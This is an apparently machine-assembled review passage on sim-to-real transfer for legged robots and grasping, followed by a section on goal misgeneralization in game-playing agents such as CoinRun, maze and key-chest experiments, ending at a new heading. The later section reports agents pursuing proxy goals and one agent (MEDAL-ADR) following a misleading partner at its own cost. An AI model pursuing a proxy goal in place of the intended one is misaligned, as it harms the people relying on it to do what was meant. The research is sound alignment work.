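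The researchers then moved the real robot's feet up and down at various speeds, letting them touch the ground and disturbing the robot by hand. In less than four minutes, they collected over a million measurements of joint movement and torque. A small network learned to predict a joint's torque from its current position error and speed, and from the same two readings 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The earlier readings let the network account for delays and the springs. On data from a trained walking policy, its average error was 0.97 Nm, compared with 5.74 Nm for the model with instant torque.

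With this network in the simulator, policies transferred to the robot without further training. One made ANYmal run at 1.5 m/s, beating its previous record of 1.2 m/s, and another got it back on its feet from nine fallen positions. Hwangbo and colleagues still randomized what they could not measure well, training on 30 versions of the robot with masses varied by up to 15% and centers of mass shifted by up to 2 cm. The policies kept working for more than three months while other people used the robot and modified it, for example by fitting a drive with a spring three times as stiff. This suggests the policies were robust, but it does not show how much of that robustness came from randomization.

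Yu and colleagues found signs of structural error even after adding a small network to their motor model. When they fitted the Darwin's torque limit to different sets of recordings, the values fell into two groups, depending on whether the robot was touching the ground. A randomization range can include both groups, but each simulated robot has only one torque limit for the whole episode.

Learned motor models remain in use. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), policies for a Unitree Go1 trained with random friction, masses and pushes had serious difficulty transferring until the developers added a motor network like ANYmal's. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead uses an extra controller to make the real motors respond like the simulated ones. With this method, policies trained in simulation controlled a robot arm, a robot with wheeled legs and a humanoid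 that walked forward steadily.

### Learning a correction from a humanoid's own runs

More athletic movements expose errors that ordinary walking can tolerate. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate jumps, kicks and athletes' celebrations. The first policies, trained in simulation with basic randomization, could perform the movements on the real robot, but not accurately.

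The researchers recorded the real robot's movements with motion capture and then replayed its commands in the simulator. Where the simulated robot moved differently, a second network learned to change the command so that the simulation matched the recording:

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t+\Delta a_t\big)$$

Here a is the recorded command and Δa is the learned correction. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump just as the real one does. The researchers added this correction to the simulator, continued training the policy there, and removed it before running the policy on the real robot.

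Because the correction depends on the robot's state and command, this method can reduce structural errors, which do not come from a single wrong mass or friction value. However, it only changes the commands, so it cannot reproduce a real effect that no command in the simulator would produce.

Collecting the data also overheated motors and broke two robots. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. The G1 moves its ankles through a mechanical linkage that is difficult to simulate. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), which presents another method for adapting legged robots with real data, names safer data collection as the next problem to solve.

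On the real robot, the correction reduced the average position error in a kick from 61 to 50 mm. In a one-legged balance that was not in the correction's training data, the error fell from 159 to 112 mm. The comparison policy had trained with basic randomization, so the correction reduced error that this level of randomization had left. Two movements are too few to show how widely the improvement holds.

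Gao and colleagues tested whether extra noise would have worked as well as the learned correction, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. Continued training with random changes to the commands reduced the error, but the learned correction reduced it further, to 126 mm. They report the best result with noise as 150 mm in one place and 173 mm in another. In a related test, the correction was largest at the ankles and knees and differed between the left and right sides. Equal noise on every joint cannot reproduce that pattern, though separate randomization for each joint might come closer.

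### Oil, sand and unknown loads

The evidence for broad randomization is strongest where engineers cannot measure the conditions in advance. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a 12 kg Unitree A1 on random uneven ground, with friction from 0.05 to 4.5 and loads of up to 6 kg. In the first stage of training, the policy received a compressed description of the current friction, load, motor strength and terrain. A second network then learned to estimate this description from the last half second of movement, so the real robot did not need the true values.

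In simulation, this policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with the same randomization but no such estimate, and 76.2% for a policy given the true description. The conditions changed during each trial and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges. Kumar and colleagues describe the policy without an estimate as very conservative, so adaptation recovered some of the performance lost to broad randomization.

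With plastic wrapped around its feet, the real robot running the full system crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. It carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training. With the estimating network switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped making progress when carrying more than 8 kg. Outdoors, the full system walked on sand and mud without failing and walked down a flight of steps in 70% of trials, though it had never trained on stairs. Many of the indoor tests had only five trials per condition.

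Kumar and colleagues did not calibrate the simulator to the robot or learn a motor model. The A1's motors may partly explain why their method still worked, because they use little gearing. According to *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, the torque of such motors follows the command closely, which leaves less structural error than in drives like ANYmal's. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to the two-legged robot Cassie and added a training stage in which the policy learned to work with imperfect estimates. Cassie then walked on foam and slippery ground and towed loads without further training.

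These results are compatible with the advice of Xie and colleagues, who accept that a policy needs varied training to adapt to difficult terrain, but distinguish this from varying the robot's properties. Bjelonic and colleagues made the same distinction with their legged robots.

Humanoid developers still randomize both the robot and its surroundings. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to use a depth camera on its head to limit the impact of a fall and stand up again. The simulated robots fell on slopes, stairs and rough ground with random friction, and had to cope with unexpected pushes and joints that briefly lost power. The training program also added noise, gaps and false obstacles to the depth images. The policy recovered from 91% of falls in simulation and worked on the real robot without further training.

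The real-world tests included falls from a platform and toward stairs, with five trials in each setting. A version without the camera sometimes hit its upper body in an unsafe way before standing up, which happened less often with the camera. Azulay and colleagues did not test a version without randomization, so the experiments do not show which of the random changes the robot needed.

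## Grasping failures at the point of contact

An error of a few millimeters can make a gripper hit the table instead of lifting an object. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, uses the term "last centimeter gap" for small errors in position or contact that make a grasp fail or cause an unsafe collision. The study, from the Swiss university EPFL, trained a policy in simulation to pick up objects, then compared a rigid gripper with a compliant one, which gives way under pressure.

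Training combined domain randomization with vision distillation and a curriculum. Vision distillation usually means that a policy guided by camera images learns to imitate one that had the simulator's exact positions. A curriculum makes the task harder during training. The simulator treated everything as rigid. The compliant gripper was used only on the real robot, and training was not changed to account for it. The results table covers tests with the robot's real work surface raised by 6 mm.

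| Gripper | Trials with a lift | Trials with a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

These percentages fit 30 trials per gripper, which would mean 19 lifts and 5 stops for the compliant gripper, against 11 lifts and 16 stops for the other. With that many trials, equally good grippers would differ this much in lifts about 7% of the time, and in stops less than 1% of the time. The compliant gripper would have had 11 fewer stops but only 8 more lifts, so it prevented dangerous collisions more reliably than it rescued grasps. Hughes reports that compliance generally helped in the other tests too, including those on objects with unfamiliar shapes.

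The abstract does not give the range of table heights used in training, so it is unclear whether that range included a 6 mm difference. If it did not, the policy was tested at a table height outside its training range. If it did, the policy mostly failed with the rigid gripper despite having trained on such heights, and widening the range would not have fixed the problem.

### Millimeters and newtons

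Contact forces change abruptly. There is no force between a fingertip and a table until they touch. If the arm then tries to move a distance d below the surface, the arm and gripper behave roughly like two springs in a row:

$$F=k\,d,\qquad \frac1k=\frac1{k_{\text{arm}}}+\frac1{k_{\text{gripper}}}$$

Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 50 N/mm and a rigid gripper has a stiffness of 200 N/mm. Their combined stiffness is 40 N/mm, so a 6 mm error produces 240 N, about the weight of a 24 kg load. With a soft gripper of 1 N/mm, the same error produces about 6 N. These numbers are invented, but the softest part always limits the force.

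A wider range of table heights helps only if the policy can tell how high the table is. Cameras may not be precise enough. OpenAI's vision network for the Rubik's Cube misjudged the cube's position by more than 6 mm on average. Suppose a policy cannot detect the height at all and has to lower its fingertips to the same level every time. If a grasp works when they stop anywhere within a window of c millimeters above the table, and the height varies evenly by up to w in either direction, the best possible success rate is

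$$P=\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{c}{2w}\Big)$$

With a window of 4 mm, the policy can succeed every time if the table height varies by 2 mm either way, but only a third of the time if it varies by 6 mm. More training cannot raise that figure. A compliant gripper that can also press 8 mm into the table without harm has a window of 12 mm, and could succeed every time over the wider range. Jin and colleagues' policies did benefit from random table heights, probably because enough of the height difference was visible in the camera image.

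Other researchers have also used soft hardware to compensate for simulation errors. *Baloo*, a large robot torso with soft arms, learned in simulation to grasp objects with its whole body. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports that it succeeded in 94.1% of simulated trials and 88% of real ones, without any special measures to help the policy transfer. The researchers argue that softness reduces the need for domain randomization. *ReDex* (2026) instead uses compliance to repair a policy after training. One finger of a robot hand yields to physical correction while the original policy controls the others, and a new policy that takes force into account then learns from the corrected movements. The original policies had trained with random object dynamics, motor gains and noise, so the researchers evidently expected randomization to leave some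 errors to correct on the real hand.

### Cardboard, tight holes and cloth

Even at the right height, a simulated contact can differ from a real one. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot moved cardboard objects, and most of its real-world failures came from unexpected slips. Cardboard compresses and its edges round off where the robot presses, but the simulator treated it as rigid. As a result, the real robot had less grip than the simulated one, and the surfaces pushed against each other at different angles. Varying the friction in simulation could imitate the weaker grip but not the changing angles.

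Training on varied contacts still helped the robot. In 40 real trials on each of four tasks, policies trained on data generated with realistic physics succeeded more often than policies whose data varied only in position. The researchers credit this to the policies having learned to recover when a contact went slightly wrong. The policies could cope with some effects of compression even though the simulator didn't model it.

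Tight fits leave less room for recovery. Parts in industrial assembly often have less than 0.1 mm of clearance, according to Zhang, Tomizuka and Li (2024) in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion*. The clearance can be negative with a soft socket, because the part has to push the socket open.

The type of grasp also matters. The nine grasping policies in *HANDFUL* (2026) all did well in simulation, with an average success rate of 94.7%, but their results on the real hand varied widely, and the simulated scores did not predict which policies would fail. Success rates fell less for grasps that used the palm than for grasps with the fingertips alone, because a larger contact area is more stable. The hand replayed its movements without feedback, which probably made the differences larger.

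Cloth is even harder to handle because it can change shape in many ways and a camera does not show how stretchy or stiff it is. He and Xu describe a policy trained with randomized appearance and physics that succeeded in about 90% of real attempts at its easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging. Across the studies they review, changing what was transferred from simulation, for example to a flinging motion that spreads the cloth, narrowed the gap between simulation and reality more than stronger randomization did. The studies' tasks and measures differ too much to rank the methods.

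### Can randomization transfer touch?

A robot that could feel the table might correct its height before pressing too hard. But touch sensors respond to tiny surface details and fast changes in force, which simulators model poorly, so He and Xu expect randomization alone to transfer touch-based policies less reliably than vision-based ones. A new wall color does not change the correct movement, but a wrong contact model changes what a touch reading means. If the same reading calls for a tighter grip in simulation and a looser one in reality, a policy that relies on it cannot be right in both.

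That expectation remains "untested for want of a controlled study", in their words. Such a study would require training policies for the same task with vision, with touch and with both, each with and without randomization, and running them all on one robot. Published comparisons change too many variables at once. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, for example, a hand's force-based grasping worked without further training on the robot, but the researchers combined touch simulation with calibration of motor current against torque and a model of uncertain motor behavior.

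The best method may depend on the sensor. Some sensors use a camera to film a soft gel as it deforms, so their readings are images. Researchers can then use the methods developed for ordinary vision, or translate each real reading into one that looks simulated. Magnetic sensors produce force-like signals instead. Reducing these to contact or no contact makes them easier to simulate, but Han, Joshi and Deng (2025) object in *Zero-shot Sim2Real Transfer for Magnet-Based Tactile Sensor on Insertion Tasks* that this discards much useful information. They aim to transfer insertion policies that use a magnetic sensor to the real robot without further training there.

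*TDC* (2026) avoids simulating exact forces. In simulation, the policy learns which direction to press, and that transfers to the real robot, but a person has to set how hard the robot presses. This division makes sense when the shape of a contact is easier to simulate than its stiffness.

He and Xu judge that research on touch is roughly as advanced as vision research was around 2018. The evidence is thin across robot learning. Of the 185 claims about transfer they graded, 145 had a comparison that isolated what had been transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

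### Finding out why a grasp failed

A dropped object may have any of three causes, each requiring a different fix. The randomization range may be too narrow, as when leftover grip tape made the palm of *DeXtreme*'s hand rougher than the policy could handle. Or the simulator may have the right parameter, but nobody varied it. *HERO* (2026) varied its humanoid's centers of mass and control delays, but without random hand masses, the hands shook rapidly and missed their targets. OpenAI suspected a similar omission when its hand struggled with a sphere. Finally, the simulator may not model the effect at all, as with the compression of cardboard, the screw holes in OpenAI's hand or the behavior of some legged robots' motors.

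Engineers can tell these apart by recording a failed trial, replaying the same commands in simulation and searching for settings that reproduce the real movement:

$$e=\min_{\mu}\sum_t\big\lVert s_t^{\text{real}}-s_t^{\text{sim}}(\mu)\big\rVert^2$$

Here, s is the measured state of the robot and object, including contact forces if the robot can measure them. The search has to include every setting in μ, even those that training held fixed, and go beyond the training ranges. Small differences grow quickly once objects touch, so it is better to compare short stretches around the moment of contact than whole trials.

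| Cause | Result of the search | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Range too narrow | A match only outside the training range | Widen the range or move its center |
| Parameter never varied | A match only after changing a fixed setting | Measure the parameter or randomize it |
| Effect missing from the simulator | No match at any setting | Add the effect or change the hardware |

If there is a match inside the training ranges, the next step is to run the policy in simulation at those settings. If it fails there too, training has left it weak in conditions it was supposed to cover, perhaps because they were rare or because the policy could not sense which conditions it was in. If it succeeds, the replay has probably left out a cause of the failure, such as an error in the camera images.

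Matching a single trial can mislead because different settings may produce the same movement. A table that is 6 mm too high and a camera that places the object 6 mm too low can lead to the same collision. The fitted settings should therefore also predict new trials with other objects and speeds. If a parameter's best value keeps changing with the conditions, the parameter is probably compensating for an effect missing from the simulation. The Darwin robot's torque limit, for example, seemed to depend on whether the robot was touching the ground.

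For the EPFL gripper, the first step would be to raise the simulated table by 6 mm. If the policy also hit that table, the cause would be its training. If it lifted the object in simulation, the cause would more likely be the real contact or the real images. The compliant gripper's success is consistent with all of these explanations, because a soft gripper tolerates small errors whatever their source.

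### Measuring before widening

When the simulator has the right parameters but the wrong values, engineers can measure the robot or train over a wider range. Rizvi and Tomar compared these options in pendulum experiments. They combined 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 measured runs with five randomization widths, from none to 50% on either side of the estimate, and trained ten policies for each combination, 250 in all. In each measured run, they applied random torques to the stand-in for the real pendulum. They then searched 3,721 pairs of mass and length for the one that best predicted the pendulum's movement.

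When any measurements were available, policies scored best without randomization. Varying mass and length by 20% around the estimate lowered the score by 18 to 35 points, and varying them by 50% lowered it by 165 to 198. Five runs brought the score to about −420, and using more than ten made almost no difference. The estimates did not have to be exact. Sensor noise biased the fit, so their average error fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 runs, but the policies still scored −337.

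In further tests, about five measured runs were enough when the sensor noise was halved, but nearly 50 were needed when it was doubled. A wide randomization range helped only when there were no measurements and the first guess was far from the truth. These results support measuring a table's height or an object's weight before randomizing it.

This result is much weaker evidence about contact, since the two simulators differed only in mass and length. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide randomization to be more useful against unmodeled friction, delay and contact. They cite an earlier study in which simply adding random forces during training was competitive with adapting on the robot when the simulator could not represent the true system.

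### Practicing around real failures

Engineers can also let the robot's own failures determine what to randomize. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, did this for vision-language-action models, the kind of policy that Jin and colleagues tested. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a model that interprets images and text examines videos of the failures. It identifies the earliest mistake, the objects involved and the conditions that seem to have caused it.
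2. The system rebuilds the scene in simulation. A person films the workspace once with a smartphone, and the robot scans the objects with its wrist camera.
3. The program varies the conditions linked to the failure and keeps the rest fixed. It adapts successful real movements to these scenes, trains the policy on them together with the original real data, and then continues with reinforcement learning.
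4. The robot tries again, and any new failures start another round.

In ordinary domain randomization, people choose the distribution of training worlds in advance. Here the distribution is an average over the N observed failures:

$$p_F(\mathcal M)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(\mathcal M)$$

Each pᵢ is a set of variations on one reconstructed failure. For example, if a robot misses a mug near the edge of the table, the program can vary the mug's position near the edge without changing the wallpaper. The variation matters because a policy trained on one exact reconstruction could memorize it.

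On four real tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.75% of trials under familiar conditions and 90.0% under unfamiliar ones. The comparison method, in which people diagnosed failures and collected new real demonstrations of the difficult cases, succeeded in 71.25% of trials under unfamiliar conditions with a matched budget. Yu and colleagues needed no new real demonstrations of how to correct the failures. The gain of 18.75 percentage points comes from the whole procedure, including the reinforcement learning, so it does not measure the benefit of randomizing around failures alone.

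The method also depends on diagnosing the failure correctly from video. A camera can show that a mug stood too close to the edge, but it cannot directly show how slippery the mug was. The rebuilt scenes also contain the simulator's structural errors. If a cardboard box slipped because it compressed, a rigid copy would not compress in any of the new scenes, even if its shape and position matched the real box exactly.

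## Whether varied training levels teach an agent the right goal

A robot can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal. It might carry every mug safely to the left of the sink when the dishwasher is on the right, which is a different failure from dropping the mug. Few robot studies test for this, because the test requires separating the goal from everything that accompanied it in training. Researchers have done so in simple video games, where a program can build a new level for every attempt and put the goal anywhere. In the best-known experiment, agents trained on many levels of the game CoinRun, always with a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, they ran past it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error.

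### A new level for every attempt

Researchers who work on games call a trained policy an agent. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward.

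A program builds each level of the game at random, varying its difficulty, its length and height, and the number of obstacles. This is domain randomization applied to a game. One type of network needed this variety to do well on new levels. After training on 100 levels, it solved 99% of them but only 67% of new ones. After training on 16,000, it solved 98% of new ones. With only 500 training levels, covering parts of the image with randomly colored rectangles also improved results on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues compare this technique to the randomization used for robots.

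But the coin was still at the right-hand end of the new levels, so an agent that just went right could have earned the same score as one that went to the coin.

### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents had learned to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. They trained the agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

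This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar experiment to explain how AI systems can acquire goals that their developers did not intend.

An agent that ignores the coin may still touch it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *CoinRun*. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins. An agent trained in the same way as Langosco and colleagues' collected 59.1% across 50,000 levels. The trained agent may have collected slightly more only because it was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

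Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they were evidently not heading for it. The agents made this error even though their network, unlike Langosco and colleagues', had a memory.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin rather than simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through. However, the network that estimated future rewards during training gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and this network had learned different proxy goals from the same training.

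### Counting the levels that matter

The levels already varied in layout and appearance, but this could not settle the goal. Randomization separates two candidate goals only in worlds where they call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this into a formula. A level θ fails to separate the intended goal from a proxy goal if

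$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here V is the expected return of policy π in level θ, R is the intended reward, and R̃ is a reward for achieving the proxy goal. When the formula holds, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, so training in that level puts no pressure on an agent to abandon the proxy.

Suppose two flawless agents play 1,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. One goes to the coin and the other goes right, and both score 1,000. Another 1,000 levels with new backgrounds and obstacles would bring both scores to 2,000. Now suppose the program moves the coin in 20 of the original 1,000 levels, and the agent that goes right hits it by chance in half of them. That agent misses ten coins and scores 990. If the program moves the coin in a share α of the levels and the agent hits it by chance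 with probability c, its average score is

$$1-\alpha(1-c)$$

| Levels with a moved coin | Agent that goes to the coin | Agent that goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The last row shows that a training score can be misleading, since an agent that scores 990 in training collects only half the coins when all of them have moved.

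A loss of ten points is also easy to overlook. Even with unlimited training levels, Cobbe and colleagues' agents failed in about 2% of them, so an agent could miss these ten coins and still seem well trained. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels separates the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score may therefore produce such an agent.

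In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made agents pursue it much more often, and higher percentages helped further. One likely reason is that an agent loses the whole reward each time it runs past the coin, and the coin is visible in the image. The learning algorithm can therefore link the loss to the missed coin, even though the average score hardly changes.

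The training levels also did not have to include every possible coin position. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed. Simply going right had missed the coin often enough during training to teach them to seek it.

If no training level separates the goals, more training does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training that might produce any agent that performs optimally in the training worlds. It proves that such training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if two goals have the same best policies in all those worlds but differ greatly elsewhere. The proof does not establish how likely this is, and real learning algorithms favor some solutions over others, so they could favor the intended one. Invariant prediction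 would not help either, because the coin and the right-hand end predict the reward equally well in every training level.

### Cheese near a corner

In Langosco and colleagues' second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

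This persistence surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer showed exactly where the cheese was. The criterion suggests an explanation. Suppose a policy heads for the corner and looks for cheese only when it gets close. If the cheese is always near the corner, this policy does almost as well in most of the training mazes as one that looks for cheese everywhere, so training on them does little to favor one policy over the other.

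Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found signs of such a mixture. They took a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region and tested it in about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71% of them. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict its choice, even after the researchers accounted for path length. Using three measures of distance, they could predict the outcome in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% if they had always guessed that the mouse would reach the cheese.

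### More keys than chests

A proxy goal can also be a means to the intended one. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

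The agent had never been rewarded for collecting keys alone. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to collect them because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests and, in training, picking up a key usually led to reward. Varying the maze layout would not separate the goal of collecting keys from that of opening chests unless some mazes had more keys than the agent needed to open the chests.

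Shah and colleagues produced a similar error by changing only the length of an attempt. Their agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, unless it had a shield. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, so some monsters nearly always remained and shields stayed useful. In 200-step attempts, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on short attempts kept collecting shields afterward and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on long ones. Training on 100-step attempts corrected this almost completely.

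### Searching for levels that separate the goals

Engineers can add training levels with moved coins or spare keys only if they have thought of the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find useful levels automatically. They built three maze games: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. Most training levels did not separate the intended goal from the proxy. The researchers varied the share of levels that did from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

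With ordinary domain randomization, agents in the corner and key games pursued the proxy goal until it differed from the intended goal in about 10% of the training levels. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

The alternative was to choose levels by regret, which is how far the agent's return in a training level falls short of the best possible return. Chen and colleagues' sim-to-real gap is the same shortfall, but not measured in a training level. In the example with 20 moved coins, the agent that goes right has a regret of 1 in the ten levels where it misses the coin and 0 in all the others. A program that repeats levels with high regret would therefore concentrate on those ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable value, its return is within ε of the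 best possible on any mix of the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. Hu and colleagues' worst-case training similarly minimizes the largest gap.

In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals, but domain randomization failed. The most effective method also made small changes to high-regret levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was highly robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

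Calculating the best return is rarely possible outside such small games, so the researchers also estimated it from the highest return that training had achieved in each level. With this estimate, the same method did worse than domain randomization in the key game. Agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program probably underestimated the best return there. These methods also need the reward to be correct in the rare levels they find. If no training level separates the goals, a program can create one only if it can make the right kind of change.

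Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between candidate goals. Their method, which the company Aligned AI owns and has not made public, used images from 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards from those levels. It produced two reward rules, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person picked the first, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. The agent then collected 71.7% of randomly placed coins, up from 59.1%. The method still depended on having levels that separated the two goals.

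### A yellow gem or a red line

Changes in appearance can separate two goals that look different, but not a coin from the right-hand end of a level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 attempts, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it.

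The training mazes had random background textures, but the line was always yellow, so an agent could earn the reward by looking for either a line or something yellow. Randomizing the line's color would have separated these two goals. In a maze with a blue line, an agent that looks for lines would still earn the reward, but one that looks for yellow would have nothing to aim for. If the line were yellow in only 250 of 1,000 mazes, the agent that looks for yellow would find it in those 250 and only by chance in the other 750. If the intended goal were yellow objects of any shape, engineers should keep the color fixed and vary the shape instead.

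In both versions, an agent could also succeed by going to any object, because each maze contains only one. To rule this out, some mazes need a second object that earns no reward.

The preference for yellow also depended on the colour of the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the images for the network made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to remove this difference, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

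A computer displays yellow as a mixture of red and green, and the network receives the two as separate channels. An agent that finds yellow lines through the green channel may therefore go to a green line, and one that uses the red channel may go to the gem. The random seed seems to determine which channel an agent uses. Background textures also mattered, since the results for red and green lines became much more alike on a black background. Randomizing a nuisance variable can therefore affect which proxy an agent learns without ruling out either one.

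Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than color. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and color, trained most of them on a second object, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Their objects and mazes differed from Langosco and colleagues', so the two results do not conflict, but neither shows that agents generally prefer color or shape. Agents trained on two goals still favored features of the first, even when the second did not share them. Retraining an agent on a corrected task may therefore leave some of the old preference.

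### Whether these agents have goals

Shah and colleagues define goals through behavior. An agent has a goal in some setting if its behavior there amounts to performing a task well. It need not represent the goal internally or desire anything. This definition avoids the objection that "goal" is too grand a word for a habit of running right.

Langosco and colleagues' definition is more demanding. It asks whether a goal explains the agent's path τ better than a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings:

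$$\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side averages over possible goals R and the right side over simple rules d, each weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if the left side is larger on average and the agent earns little reward. In a small grid world, this test put the probability that a path was goal-directed at over 99.9% for paths that led to the goal's old location, and at about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The researchers generated these paths with a program, so they tested the definition rather than a trained agent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define "little reward".

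The mazes provide better evidence of a goal than CoinRun does, because reaching a corner takes a different route in each maze. In CoinRun, a program with no goal can run right. Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Raising a single value in one of these channels often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze, though it was hard to steer to some places. The network therefore contained a representation of the cheese's position that influenced where the mouse went.

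Brown and Young tested whether their agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in held-out pairs. About 90% of the predictions were right. This consistency makes it useful to describe an agent as having preferences, but it does not show how the network produces them.

The CoinRun agents may instead have been unable to recognize or reach a coin in an unfamiliar place. To exclude such failures of ability, Shah and colleagues count an error as goal misgeneralization only if the agent could achieve the intended goal, and they accept quick retraining as evidence that it could. Armstrong and colleagues' agent improved after only 100,000 further training steps, compared with 200 million in its original training. In one level, the original agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand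 wall with the coin behind it, while the retrained agent went back for the coin. These results suggest that the original agent already had most of the necessary skills.

Whether an agent's choice is wrong can also depend on what its designers intended. In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, wherever it is. In the test with the gem and the red line, training had never rewarded either object, so the agents' choice was wrong only if the designers wanted lines. These agents also had to infer the goal from rewards alone, whereas many robot policies receive it as an input.

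These are small games, and the researchers designed most of them to produce the error. As Shah and colleagues point out, they do not show how common the error is in practice. One of their cases, however, arose in MEDAL-ADR, an agent that other researchers had built to learn by watching and had trained with automatic domain randomization (ADR). It earned points for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the new partner and losing points, though its inputs included its past rewards and it could in principle have noticed the mistake. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. MEDAL-ADR's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

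## Whether robots follow the goal they are given

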